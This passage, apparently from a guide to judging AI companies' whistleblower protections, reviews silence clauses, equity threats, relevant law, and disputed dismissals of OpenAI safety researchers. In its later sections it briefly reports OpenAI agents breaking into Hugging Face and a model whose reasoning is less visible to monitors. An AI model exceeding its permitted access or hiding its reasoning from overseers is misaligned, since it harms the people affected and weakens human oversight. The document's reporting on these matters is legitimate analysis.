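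Anthropic's score of 5.5 applies only to breaches of its RSP. Anthropic has no public text to score for dangers the RSP doesn't address, while OpenAI's 4.6 still applies to them. OpenAI's public policy covers a wider range of concerns, consistent with The Information's early 2026 headline, "OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy." By July the institute had ranked Anthropic first, which fits the narrower case of a company breaking its own safety framework.

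## Judging non-disparagement, confidentiality and equity clauses

A company can publish a reporting policy that passes every essential test and still silence its staff through their contracts. For example, the policy might let an engineer take a safety concern to any regulator and promise that nobody will punish her for it. When she resigns, the company might hand her an exit agreement that forbids her to criticise the company or even mention the agreement. The company can sue her for breaking the agreement, but she probably can't sue the company for breaking the policy. Many agreements also contain an "entire agreement" clause, which makes the signed document replace earlier promises, including any in the policy.

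Anyone judging a policy should ask for the contracts that go with it. Staff sign these at different times, and the harshest terms may be in the ones they see last.

### The documents to collect

| Document | When staff usually see it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Offer letter or employment contract | Before joining | Forced arbitration; a duty to sign further papers on leaving; outside the US, a ban on criticism |
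| Confidentiality agreement | On joining | A definition that covers everything non-public; missing carve-outs; a ban on criticism among the secrecy terms |
| Equity plan, award agreement and the founding documents of any company that holds the shares | After joining, or only on request | Power to cancel or buy back vested shares; power to choose who may sell; the words "sole discretion" |
| Severance or exit agreement | On leaving | Permanent non-disparagement; secrecy about the agreement; waiver of whistleblower awards; a short deadline |
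| Staff handbook and IT rules | On joining, with later changes | Power to inspect personal devices; limits on messaging apps |

An offer letter can commit a worker to terms she hasn't seen. OpenAI's staff agreed in advance to sign a "general release" when they left, which normally means a promise not to sue over past disputes. The release OpenAI then gave them also banned criticism of the company. An applicant should ask for the text of any document the offer requires her to sign later.

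The equity documents need the closest reading. Vested shares are those a worker has already earned and would normally expect to keep. A cancellation clause lets the company take them back, and a buy-back clause lets it purchase them, sometimes for much less than they are worth. At a company whose shares don't trade on an exchange, staff also depend on tender offers, which are occasional sales that the company arranges with investors. A worker the company leaves out still owns her shares but may have no way to sell them.

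Forced arbitration sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, so the public may never learn about a claim of retaliation. Sarbanes-Oxley bars companies from forcing retaliation claims brought under it into arbitration, but most other employment claims have no such exemption.

Rules on devices can expose a worker before any dispute begins. If a company has the right to inspect any device used for work, it may be able to read her messages to a lawyer or journalist on a personal phone she also uses for work email. Rules on messaging apps have ordinary purposes, such as keeping records, but they also let a company discipline someone for using the wrong app without discussing what she wrote. OpenAI's reporting policy counts the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct.

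### OpenAI's exit agreements

According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (aysja, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI had been asking departing staff since at least 2017 to sign lifelong agreements. The agreements banned criticism and any other act that might damage the company's finances or reputation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told staff that the provision threatening their equity dated from 2019.

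Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance, according to TIME. By refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity, which he estimated was at least 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal preserved his right to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still barred him from publishing what he had learned there.

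On 17 May 2024, Vox published the first account of OpenAI's exit agreement, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024). Piper reported that former employees who refused to sign the agreement, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. This secrecy helps explain how the terms lasted for years. Former staff couldn't warn new recruits, and outsiders couldn't tell whether someone who had left quietly had no complaints or had signed away the right to voice them.

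Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Days later, Vox published leaked documents showing that he and other senior executives had signed papers that put equity at risk, as Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* recounts. Altman had signed the 2023 founding documents of the company that held staff equity. They allowed it to cancel the vested equity of anyone it dismissed and to decide who could take part in share sales. His signature shows that he approved the documents, but not that he had read every clause.

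The leaked papers also showed how OpenAI applied pressure. It gave at least two people seven days to sign long, complex agreements, and pushed back when one of them asked for another week to get legal advice. When another employee refused the first version and hired a lawyer, OpenAI dropped the threat to cancel his equity but told him he couldn't join future tender offers unless he signed. Altman's statement that nobody had lost vested equity could therefore be true while a former employee had millions of dollars in shares he couldn't sell.

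A later sale shows how much that threat was worth. In late 2024, about 400 current and former OpenAI staff could sell shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 each, up to $10 million per person (Goldman, 2024, *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*). A former employee with 10,000 shares who wasn't invited would have missed the chance to sell them for $2.1 million. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have now cashed out US$14 billion (Wilson, 2026, *AI liquidity*), so being excluded from a sale can cost more than it used to.

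OpenAI reversed course on 23 May 2024. In a memo reported by NBC Los Angeles, it told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed exit papers. It also said it would not enforce their non-disparagement terms and would remove these terms from its standard exit papers. It made an exception for people with mutual clauses, in which the company also promises not to criticise the person leaving, so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees.

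OpenAI was vaguer about share sales at first. In May a spokesperson said only that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price as others and that OpenAI didn't expect this to change. In June CNBC reported that OpenAI had changed its policy on tender offers. Documents OpenAI shared with stakeholders said that current and former staff would have the same sales limit and could take part at the same time. Former staff took part in the SoftBank sale, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI's critics did. A company can change such a policy again, so an evaluator should check whether the equity papers themselves include the right to sell on equal terms.

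### The complaint to the SEC

In the summer of 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a formal complaint with the SEC. In a letter dated 1 July, they asked its chair to act against agreements that discouraged staff from approaching regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, made them waive whistleblower awards, and included non-disparagement terms with no exemption for reports to the SEC. These allegations are legally more serious than a ban on public criticism, because federal rules specifically forbid companies to obstruct such reports.

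Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint and on 1 August asked OpenAI for its revised agreements and for records of every request by staff since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). The second demand was a good test because such requests would suggest that staff believed they needed permission, and refusing one would be evidence of obstruction.

According to the Press Herald (2024), OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected reports to any government agency and that it had voided non-disparagement terms "for all current and former employees" in May. Its statement in May had excluded mutual clauses, so either OpenAI had since dropped that exception or the reply was too broad. The Information noted that by 2026 OpenAI had removed the policy that tied vested equity to signing. The SEC doesn't normally confirm whether it is investigating a company,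 so its silence isn't evidence for or against the complaint.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

Soon after the OpenAI reports, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, alleged that Anthropic had also asked some staff to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied publicly in July 2024 that the company had included such terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. He said Anthropic had never linked them to vested equity and had started removing them on 1 June because their routine use conflicted with its mission.

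McCandlish said that anyone who had signed an agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. He added that Anthropic regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether staff could mention them. A former employee replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence or terms. By then, Anthropic had released him from it completely.

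Anthropic's terms put much less money at risk than OpenAI's. Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, and someone who refuses to sign loses a payment she hasn't yet earned. People who resigned from OpenAI could lose pay they had already earned. But the two companies were similarly secretive, and Anthropic explained its practice only after an outsider raised it.

Anthropic's exception for safety concerns requires someone to decide what counts as safety. Critics asked whether the company would still enforce old agreements on other subjects, such as its business conduct. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements that July, which resolves the question for people who left afterward. A former employee with an older agreement should get a written release that covers every subject.

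### Later cases at Meta and Google

Meta has enforced its non-disparagement clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy, who signed the agreement when she left the company and published a critical memoir in 2025. Meta persuaded an arbitrator to stop her promoting the book or making disparaging remarks. According to the Future of Life Institute, a British member of parliament said that she faced a $50,000 fine for each breach of the order. Meta's defence is that she signed voluntarily. The non-disparagement clause restricted what she could say, and the arbitration clause kept the dispute out of public court.

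Two people brought Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism to light in October 2026. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a London research engineer, resigned over the company's current military contracts. She spoke publicly despite the clause in her contract. The same day, Andreas Kirsch posted his version of the clause, which had no exemption for protected disclosures. According to IBTimes UK, he had already raised it inside the company through a formal protected disclosure in September and said that nothing had changed. Nine days after they went public, Google promised not to enforce the clause against people who leave, a change that *'Nice face of the devil'* (Breese, 2026) credits to Liguori's resignation.

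Staff want Google to delete the clause from existing contracts as well, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. They have good reason, since later management could withdraw an informal promise, and former employees who haven't heard of it will still keep quiet. When a company announces a reversal, an evaluator should check whether it has amended the contracts, sent each person a signed release, or only said it won't enforce the clause. New hires at Google are still bound by the ban while they work there.

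### What the law forbids

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede reports to the commission, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Whistleblower Network News points out that the rule also covers privately held companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

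In 2015, in the first case under the rule, the SEC fined KBR, an engineering contractor, $130,000. KBR had required witnesses in some internal investigations to sign a statement that they could be fired if they discussed the matter without approval from its legal department. The SEC imposed the fine even though it knew of no one whom the statement had stopped from speaking, and even though KBR agreed to change the wording and contact staff who had signed. A company therefore can't excuse a clause by saying that it never enforced it. The fines are small for a large AI developer, and the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. A clause that exempts those reports can comply with the rule while banning every other kind of criticism.

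California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, goes further by barring employers from using non-disparagement terms to stop staff from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, whether to a regulator, a friend or a newspaper. A separation agreement with such a term must include a sentence preserving this right and give the worker at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally include exactly five business days.

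However, the Act lets companies protect trade secrets and other confidential information unrelated to unlawful workplace acts. A former engineer who thinks a lawful release is dangerous can't rely on the Act. The Act is also less certain to cover a breach of SB 53 than harassment or discrimination, because a court would have to decide whether the breach happened "in the workplace".

A separate part of California's Labor Code forbids employers from making staff keep quiet about working conditions. In 2016 a Google product manager sued under the state's labour laws, arguing that the company's confidentiality agreements essentially barred staff from saying anything about it, even to each other (Fortune, 2016). His complaint illustrates how a confidentiality agreement that defines secrets broadly enough can stop staff from criticising the company, as a non-disparagement clause would.

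The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 makes non-disclosure and non-disparagement clauses unenforceable in disputes over sexual assault and harassment, if the worker signed before the dispute arose. It doesn't apply to AI safety concerns, or to clauses that a worker accepts in a later settlement.

The US labour board has offered wider protection, but that protection is now less dependable. In 2023 the board ruled, in a case about the hospital McLaren Macomb, that an employer breaks labour law merely by offering a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The ruling never covered supervisors. The Future of Life Institute notes that the board also found such clauses at Meta illegal. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the result against the hospital without adopting the board's broader reasoning. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance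 that had urged a wide reading of the ruling. The ruling remained, but the board's membership has since changed, and new majorities often overturn their predecessors' decisions. A worker should ask a lawyer whether the ruling still holds before signing an agreement on the assumption that such a clause is void.

Workers in Britain have a clearer rule. IBTimes UK explains that section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term that tries to prevent a protected disclosure. Kirsch's clause is void to that extent, even though it contains no exemption. But a protected disclosure must tend to show a specified failure, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. Liguori's objection that her employer shouldn't work with armed forces may not qualify. One Google employee argued that an unenforceable ban must be there to intimidate people. It can have that effect,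 because few engineers know which parts of their contract a court would strike out.

### What a strong carve-out says

A vague carve-out, like a vague reporting policy, helps only workers who already know the law. A strong carve-out names the people and bodies workers may tell, including any regulator, law enforcement agency, legislator or lawyer. It covers dangers as well as breaches of law, and documents as well as conversations. It also states that workers need no permission, need not notify the company and may keep any whistleblower award.

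US contracts should also explain that workers are immune from trade-secret liability for confidential reports to officials and lawyers. An employer that leaves out this notice cannot recover extra damages or legal fees if it later sues that worker under the federal trade-secrets law. A missing notice is an easily spotted sign that the contract is old or careless.

Even a perfect carve-out for government reports protects only what someone tells the government. Suppose a former employee tells the attorney general that her old company rushed its safety tests, then repeats the criticism on a podcast, using only facts the company has published. The carve-out covers her report to the attorney general, but if she signed a non-disparagement clause, the podcast breaks it. Wynn-Williams was in a similar position in April 2025, when she could testify to a Senate subcommittee about Meta but could not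 promote her own book.

The right to report to government agencies isn't enough at AI companies, because officials may have no power to act on a lawful danger. If the attorney general can't delay a release, public argument may be the only pressure left, and customers, legislators and future recruits all depend on it. OpenAI's reply to Grassley had to say both that staff could go to government agencies and that the company had voided its non-disparagement terms, because either assurance alone would have left a large gap.

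### The companies' case for silence clauses

Companies can fairly say that these terms are common. Shen (2024), a lawyer who opposes non-disparagement clauses, writes in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* that they have been standard in separation agreements for years. Dismissals are often messy, and a former employee can give a one-sided account that the company can't answer without revealing private details about colleagues. A company that offers severance is partly paying to avoid this, and the worker can refuse the money. Keeping the sum secret also stops the next person from demanding the same amount.

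The argument about choice holds when a company offers a few weeks' extra pay for signing. It fails for vested equity, which the worker has already earned, and it is weak for a clause in an employment contract that an applicant has little power to change. It also doesn't justify keeping the clause secret, because a company can keep the amount of a payment confidential and still let people say they have agreed not to criticise the company.

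Defamation law already lets a company sue over damaging false statements, and a confidentiality agreement protects its secrets. A non-disparagement clause also bans opinions and criticism that is true and not secret. That may do little harm when the dispute is about an unpleasant manager. At an AI developer, it can stop a former safety researcher from saying that the company takes too many risks, a judgement few outsiders could make as well. If a company is worried about personal attacks on colleagues, it can ban those for a year and still allow criticism of its own conduct.

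OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped using non-disparagement clauses as standard in 2024 and have continued to hire and raise money, which suggests that frontier developers can manage without them. The case for confidentiality clauses is much stronger, because a leak of model weights or security details could cause real harm. That risk justifies protecting precisely defined secrets, but a contract that covers "all non-public information" goes far beyond that.

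### A weak contract and a strong one, line by line

The wording below is invented, but most of the weak terms resemble ones in the cases above.

| Subject | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | "You will never disparage the Company." | "You may criticise the Company, in public or in private." |
| Secrets | "You will keep all non-public information confidential." | "You will protect trade secrets, security details and personal data. You may say that you raised a safety concern and describe it in general terms." |
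| Government | "You may make disclosures required by law." | "You may give any public authority information or documents about a violation or danger, without telling us, and keep any award." |
| The agreement itself | "You will not reveal that this agreement exists." | "You may show this agreement to anyone. Only the amount of your severance is confidential." |
| Vested shares | "The Company may cancel or repurchase vested shares at its sole discretion." | "Your vested shares are yours, whatever you say about us and whether or not you sign anything on leaving." |
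| Share sales | "The Company will decide who may take part." | "You may sell on the same terms as current staff." |
| Disputes | "A private arbitrator will settle all disputes." | "You may take any dispute about retaliation or disclosure to court." |
| Conflicts | "This agreement replaces all earlier promises." | "If our reporting policy gives you more freedom to speak, the policy prevails." |

The weak clause on government disclosures, which allows only those required by law, is the easiest to misread. It seems to permit whistleblowing, but the law rarely requires anyone to report a concern. The clause would not cover an employee's voluntary warning to the attorney general, though a court might still refuse to enforce the contract against her.

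The lines also depend on one another. If a company deleted the ban on criticism but kept its discretion over share sales, a former employee waiting for the next tender offer would still have a strong reason to say nothing. An evaluator should therefore fail the whole set if either equity line is weak. The strong line on secrets carries a risk for the company, since a general description of a concern may still embarrass it or hint at how a model works. A company could reasonably ask to check a draft for trade secrets within a few days, as long as it can't object to anything else.

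An applicant has the most leverage before she accepts the job. She can ask for the equity plan and the current exit agreement along with the offer letter, and ask the company to confirm in writing that neither contains a silence clause. A company that has dropped these terms has little reason to refuse.

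## Judging whether a company follows its policy

A company whose policy and contracts look good can still ignore reports or punish the people who make them. An evaluator therefore needs evidence of what happened to past reports and to the people who made them.

### The evidence to ask for

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | Whether staff use the channel | A low number can mean few problems or frightened staff |
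| Share made anonymously | Whether staff trust the company with their names | A high share may only mean that the anonymous tool is easy to use |
| Share upheld | Whether investigators take reports seriously | A company can uphold minor complaints and reject serious ones |
| Time to close | Whether reporters get a timely answer | Averages leave out the hard cases that are still open |
| Retaliation complaints | Whether reporters suffer for it | People who have left, or signed severance agreements, may not complain |
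| Staff awareness | Whether people know the channel and who reads the reports | Finishing a training course is not the same as knowing |
| Outside audits | Whether anyone independent has tested the system | An auditor may check only that a procedure exists |
| Treatment of past critics | What staff expect to happen to them | Few cases become public, and each side chooses what to tell |

A company should give separate figures for safety concerns and ordinary misconduct. Large employers receive many reports about things like harassment and expenses, so the yearly total could look healthy even if nobody had reported a safety concern. Rates based on only a few reports also need careful reading. If four people report safety concerns and the company upholds two, the upheld rate is 50%, but one different decision would have made it 25% or 75%.

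A useful audit tests the reporting channel itself. The auditor could send an anonymous test report, time the replies and check whether anyone tried to identify the sender. They could also pick closed cases at random and ask the people who reported them, through the anonymous tool, whether the company's file matches what happened.

### What AI companies have published

None of the frontier developers in the Future of Life Institute's index publishes annual whistleblowing statistics. In 2024 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked Sam Altman how staff were using OpenAI's new AI safety hotline and how the company followed up on reports, according to CapEdge. OpenAI still doesn't publish figures on either.

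The large companies should already have some of the data, because SB 53 requires them to brief their officers and directors every quarter. A company could publish totals from those briefings.

Anthropic has disclosed a little more about breaches of its RSP than other companies have about breaches of their policies. In October 2024 it listed ways it had fallen short in the policy's first year, including a set of evaluations it finished three days late, and said these lapses posed minimal risk. A company that admits small breaches gives staff some reason to think it will listen to reports of larger ones. But Anthropic chose which lapses to list, and outsiders can't tell how many employees have used its channel for reporting RSP violations, how many reports the company upheld, or whether the people who made them still work there.

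### Few reports: health or fear

Suppose a company with 5,000 staff receives 20 reports in a year. An anonymous survey can help interpret that number by asking staff whether they saw something that year that they thought they should report. If 1% did, 50 people had a concern and at most 40% of them reported it. If 10% did, 500 people had a concern and at most 4% reported it.

Frightened staff may not answer a survey honestly, so an outside firm should run it and the company should publish the response rate. Changes in reporting over time are also useful evidence. If reports fall sharply after the company dismisses a critic, or many more people start reporting anonymously, fear is a more likely explanation than a sudden improvement in conduct.

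The best evidence that many reports are a good sign is a 2020 George Washington University study that linked them with fewer fines and lawsuits. The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used Navex records to compare how heavily a company's staff used its reporting system with the company's later legal troubles. An increase in use of one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average company and one with heavier use than five in six companies, went with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over the next three years.

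The link may not be causal, and the result may not apply well to AI safety. Fines and lawsuits mostly follow breaches of law, so a warning about a lawful but dangerous release might never affect either. The study is a good reason to worry about a large company with almost no reports, but a weak basis for ranking two companies by their number of reports.

### Warnings that executives heard

Without statistics, an evaluator can still trace what happened to individual warnings. According to The Next Web's *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (2026), the lawmakers wrote in a letter citing The New York Times that two employees had warned executives months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The employees said the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives answered that they needed quick testing to keep to the release schedule.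 The lawmakers added that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter from one of them, Representative Greg Casar.

OpenAI staff had also warned management and the board about weak internal security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, which summarises a report based on five sources. Some of them concluded that management cared more about competing with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. One source said an executive moved a quarter of the engineers in one division to security work in August 2026.

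Nobody alleges that OpenAI punished these employees for their warnings. But the cases are relevant because many people stay silent for fear that speaking up won't change anything. Executives may reject a warning in good faith and turn out to be wrong, so a bad outcome doesn't prove that they ignored it. An evaluator would want to know whether anyone recorded the warnings, who decided against acting, and whether anyone explained the decision to the employees.

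### The dismissals of October 2026

The clearest recent test of OpenAI's promise not to retaliate came on 1 October 2026, when the company dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Most of what outsiders know about the events comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three wanted to preserve "monitorability", the ability to supervise a model by reading the notes it writes while working on a problem (its chain of thought). Balesni and Korbak led an influential 2025 paper on the subject before joining OpenAI, and Wang was a co-author. Their concern became urgent with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI acknowledged a substantial decrease in monitorability in its documentation, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s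 ironic credibility problem*.

In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni shared a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and sent it to Greenblatt, without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

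Korbak dealt with Greenblatt for a different reason. OpenAI had let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, examine records of the Hugging Face breach, and had named Korbak to the team working with the nonprofit. METR contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the records. Korbak says he and Greenblatt communicated through OpenAI's Slack and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak inquiry, and its security investigators called in the three researchers, among others. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set those chats to delete messages automatically.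 About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

### The two accounts

The researchers say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for firing them and put nothing in writing. Korbak says he was told it was because of how he had communicated with METR, and he told the Journal that OpenAI had objected to "unsanctioned channels". "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he was told that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets.

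Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She says the company gave her that access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so outsiders can't tell what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

OpenAI told NPR that all three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings. In a statement carried by Financial Express, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the inquiry had found a breach of trust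 "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". They praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas and said that the company was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They gave no details of the breach, because OpenAI generally keeps individual employment matters private.

The researchers' letter, published on 8 October, went to members of OpenAI's board and its safety bodies. In it, they deny being the source of The Information's story and say they don't believe they exceeded their mandate in dealing with outsiders. They also say they kept board members and top executives informed, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Greenblatt also denies giving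 reporters confidential information.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Balesni could have removed everything he considered secret and still have sent something that OpenAI considered secret. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR's investigators, but not to do it on Signal. If so, the dispute is partly about who decides what counts as a secret and whether OpenAI had made its rules clear. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a post by Zvi on an AI newsletter, reports that the letter urged OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess the limits. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's main recommendations, which were to keep its promises on outside auditors, preserve monitorability and support open dialogue with outside researchers. Its public statement the next day did not include rules for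 working with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI also had reason to worry about insiders. On 13 October the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on charges of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. That case has no known link to the three researchers, but it helps explain why a security team might take deleted messages seriously.

### Congress and the law

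Casar called the dismissals "outrageous" when they became public. In the letter of 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They also sent 11 groups of questions, due by 13 November, asking what the three had shared and with whom, why it was a firing offence, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. No reply appears to have become public by early December, and none of the three researchers appears to have sued. The signatories could not compel an answer because their party was in the minority. When Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, its committees could issue subpoenas.

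If OpenAI dismissed the researchers for sharing information with an outside group, US law probably doesn't protect them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), said he knew of no law covering such disclosures and that there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgement on whether the dismissals were right.

The researchers give a different reason for their dismissal, which could change the legal answer. Korbak believes that OpenAI dismissed him for spending months warning colleagues that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models. If so, SB 53 might apply, since a safety researcher is likely to count as a covered employee. But a general loss of the ability to monitor models may not be specific enough to meet the law's test of catastrophic danger.

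Koch and his co-authors object that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for sharing it. But a company can work with an evaluator and still control what employees send it, as it does with financial auditors. The objection is stronger in the case of Korbak, whose assigned work was to deal with that evaluator.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to pull back from outside evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four such evaluators, including METR, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, one of the four, has since complained about its access, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

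The dismissals may have made other staff more cautious. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute and gives no numbers, but the fear would be reasonable whatever OpenAI's motive for the dismissals. OpenAI's denial can't reassure remaining staff, because a company that had retaliated would also have reason to deny it.

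### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner worked on the team responsible for controlling future superhuman AI, and Izmailov had spent time on it. Aschenbrenner later said that he had sent the board a memo raising concerns about the company's security. The main official reason for firing him was that he had shared a different document, a set of ideas, with outside researchers six months earlier. But he says OpenAI also told him that the security memo was why it fired him instead of just warning him, as Zvi recounts in *OpenAI #8*. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

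In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Too little evidence is public for outsiders to judge whether the accusation is true or, even if it is, whether OpenAI was retaliating against her for opposing the plan.

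Critics see a pattern in these cases, but the public hears about a dismissal mainly when the person was a known critic. OpenAI may have dismissed many others for leaks or misconduct without anyone outside noticing. The more often OpenAI dismisses people for such breaches, the weaker the three disputed cases are as evidence of retaliation.

### Telling retaliation from enforcement

Outsiders can't observe a company's motive for dismissing someone, but they can examine the timing, the written reasons, how the company treated similar cases and whether anyone independent reviewed the decision.

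A dismissal soon after a complaint is suspicious, but an evaluator needs three dates: when the worker raised the concern, when the company learned of the alleged breach, and when it acted. Retaliation is more likely if the company knew about the alleged breach for months and acted only after the complaint. Aschenbrenner's case may fit this pattern, since the document at issue was six months old, but that depends on when OpenAI learned of the alleged breach.

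In the October case, OpenAI opened its inquiry soon after a press leak and dismissed the researchers within about a month of the story. That timing fits ordinary enforcement. But the story exposed a design choice that the researchers had been criticising for months, so an executive who resented their criticism may have seen them as the obvious suspects, which would also fit the timing.

The most useful comparison is with people who did the same thing but had not criticised the company. OpenAI's investigators questioned others besides the three. If they also used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain why it treated the three differently. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice across Silicon Valley, so some of his former colleagues probably use them too.

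An evaluator can also look at how the company treats critics who broke no rules. Korbak had publicly written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he could say so. Wang was one of more than 1,000 staff at leading AI companies who signed a July letter calling for slower development. If OpenAI punished every critic, it would have had many more people to dismiss. But a company could tolerate public criticism and still punish people who threatened a particular product or helped an outside investigation.

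In the 2024 case, OpenAI also dismissed Izmailov over the alleged leaking, and he isn't known to have sent the board a similar memo. This slightly favours OpenAI's account, though nobody outside the company knows whether the two men did the same thing.

A written reason should name the rule, the date, the information and the recipient, so that the worker can respond and others can see if the company later changes its explanation. Differing reasons are not suspicious in themselves, because three people can break three different rules. It is more troubling that the three researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, while OpenAI told the public that there was more to the case than the researchers had described. Balesni invited the company to write to them directly with any specific concerns and predicted that it would not.

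US employers usually don't have to give written reasons, and a lawyer may advise against it, so the lack of a letter is weak evidence of a bad motive. But without one, OpenAI's staff can't work out what to avoid.

Outsiders have little reason to trust a decision by an investigator who answers to the people the worker criticised, even if the decision is correct. OpenAI's own security team ran the inquiry, and the company has not announced an independent review. A review within its ordinary process would not be enough, because under its reporting policy investigators agree the outcome of a misconduct case with a manager. The board could instead ask an outside lawyer to read the files, interview both sides and publish a short finding, without disclosing trade secrets.

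In October, OpenAI dismissed three prominent safety researchers without a public comparison with similar cases, written reasons or an independent review, which could have ruled out retaliation. These tests therefore don't establish whether it retaliated. An evaluator should mark OpenAI as "unknown" on retaliation and as a fail on giving its staff a way to check.

There may also have been neither deliberate retaliation nor a serious breach. Balesni said that part of him wishes the cause were a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Investigators under pressure to find a leaker could have mistaken ordinary precautions for signs of guilt. That would still matter to anyone thinking of reporting a concern, because a careless inquiry can get a worker fired just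 as a malicious one can.

Several facts remain unknown:

- what information OpenAI thinks each researcher mishandled, and who received it;
- what the deleted messages contained;
- whether OpenAI had told staff in writing that they could not use Signal with an approved evaluator;
- how it treated the other people it questioned;
- who gave The Information its story.

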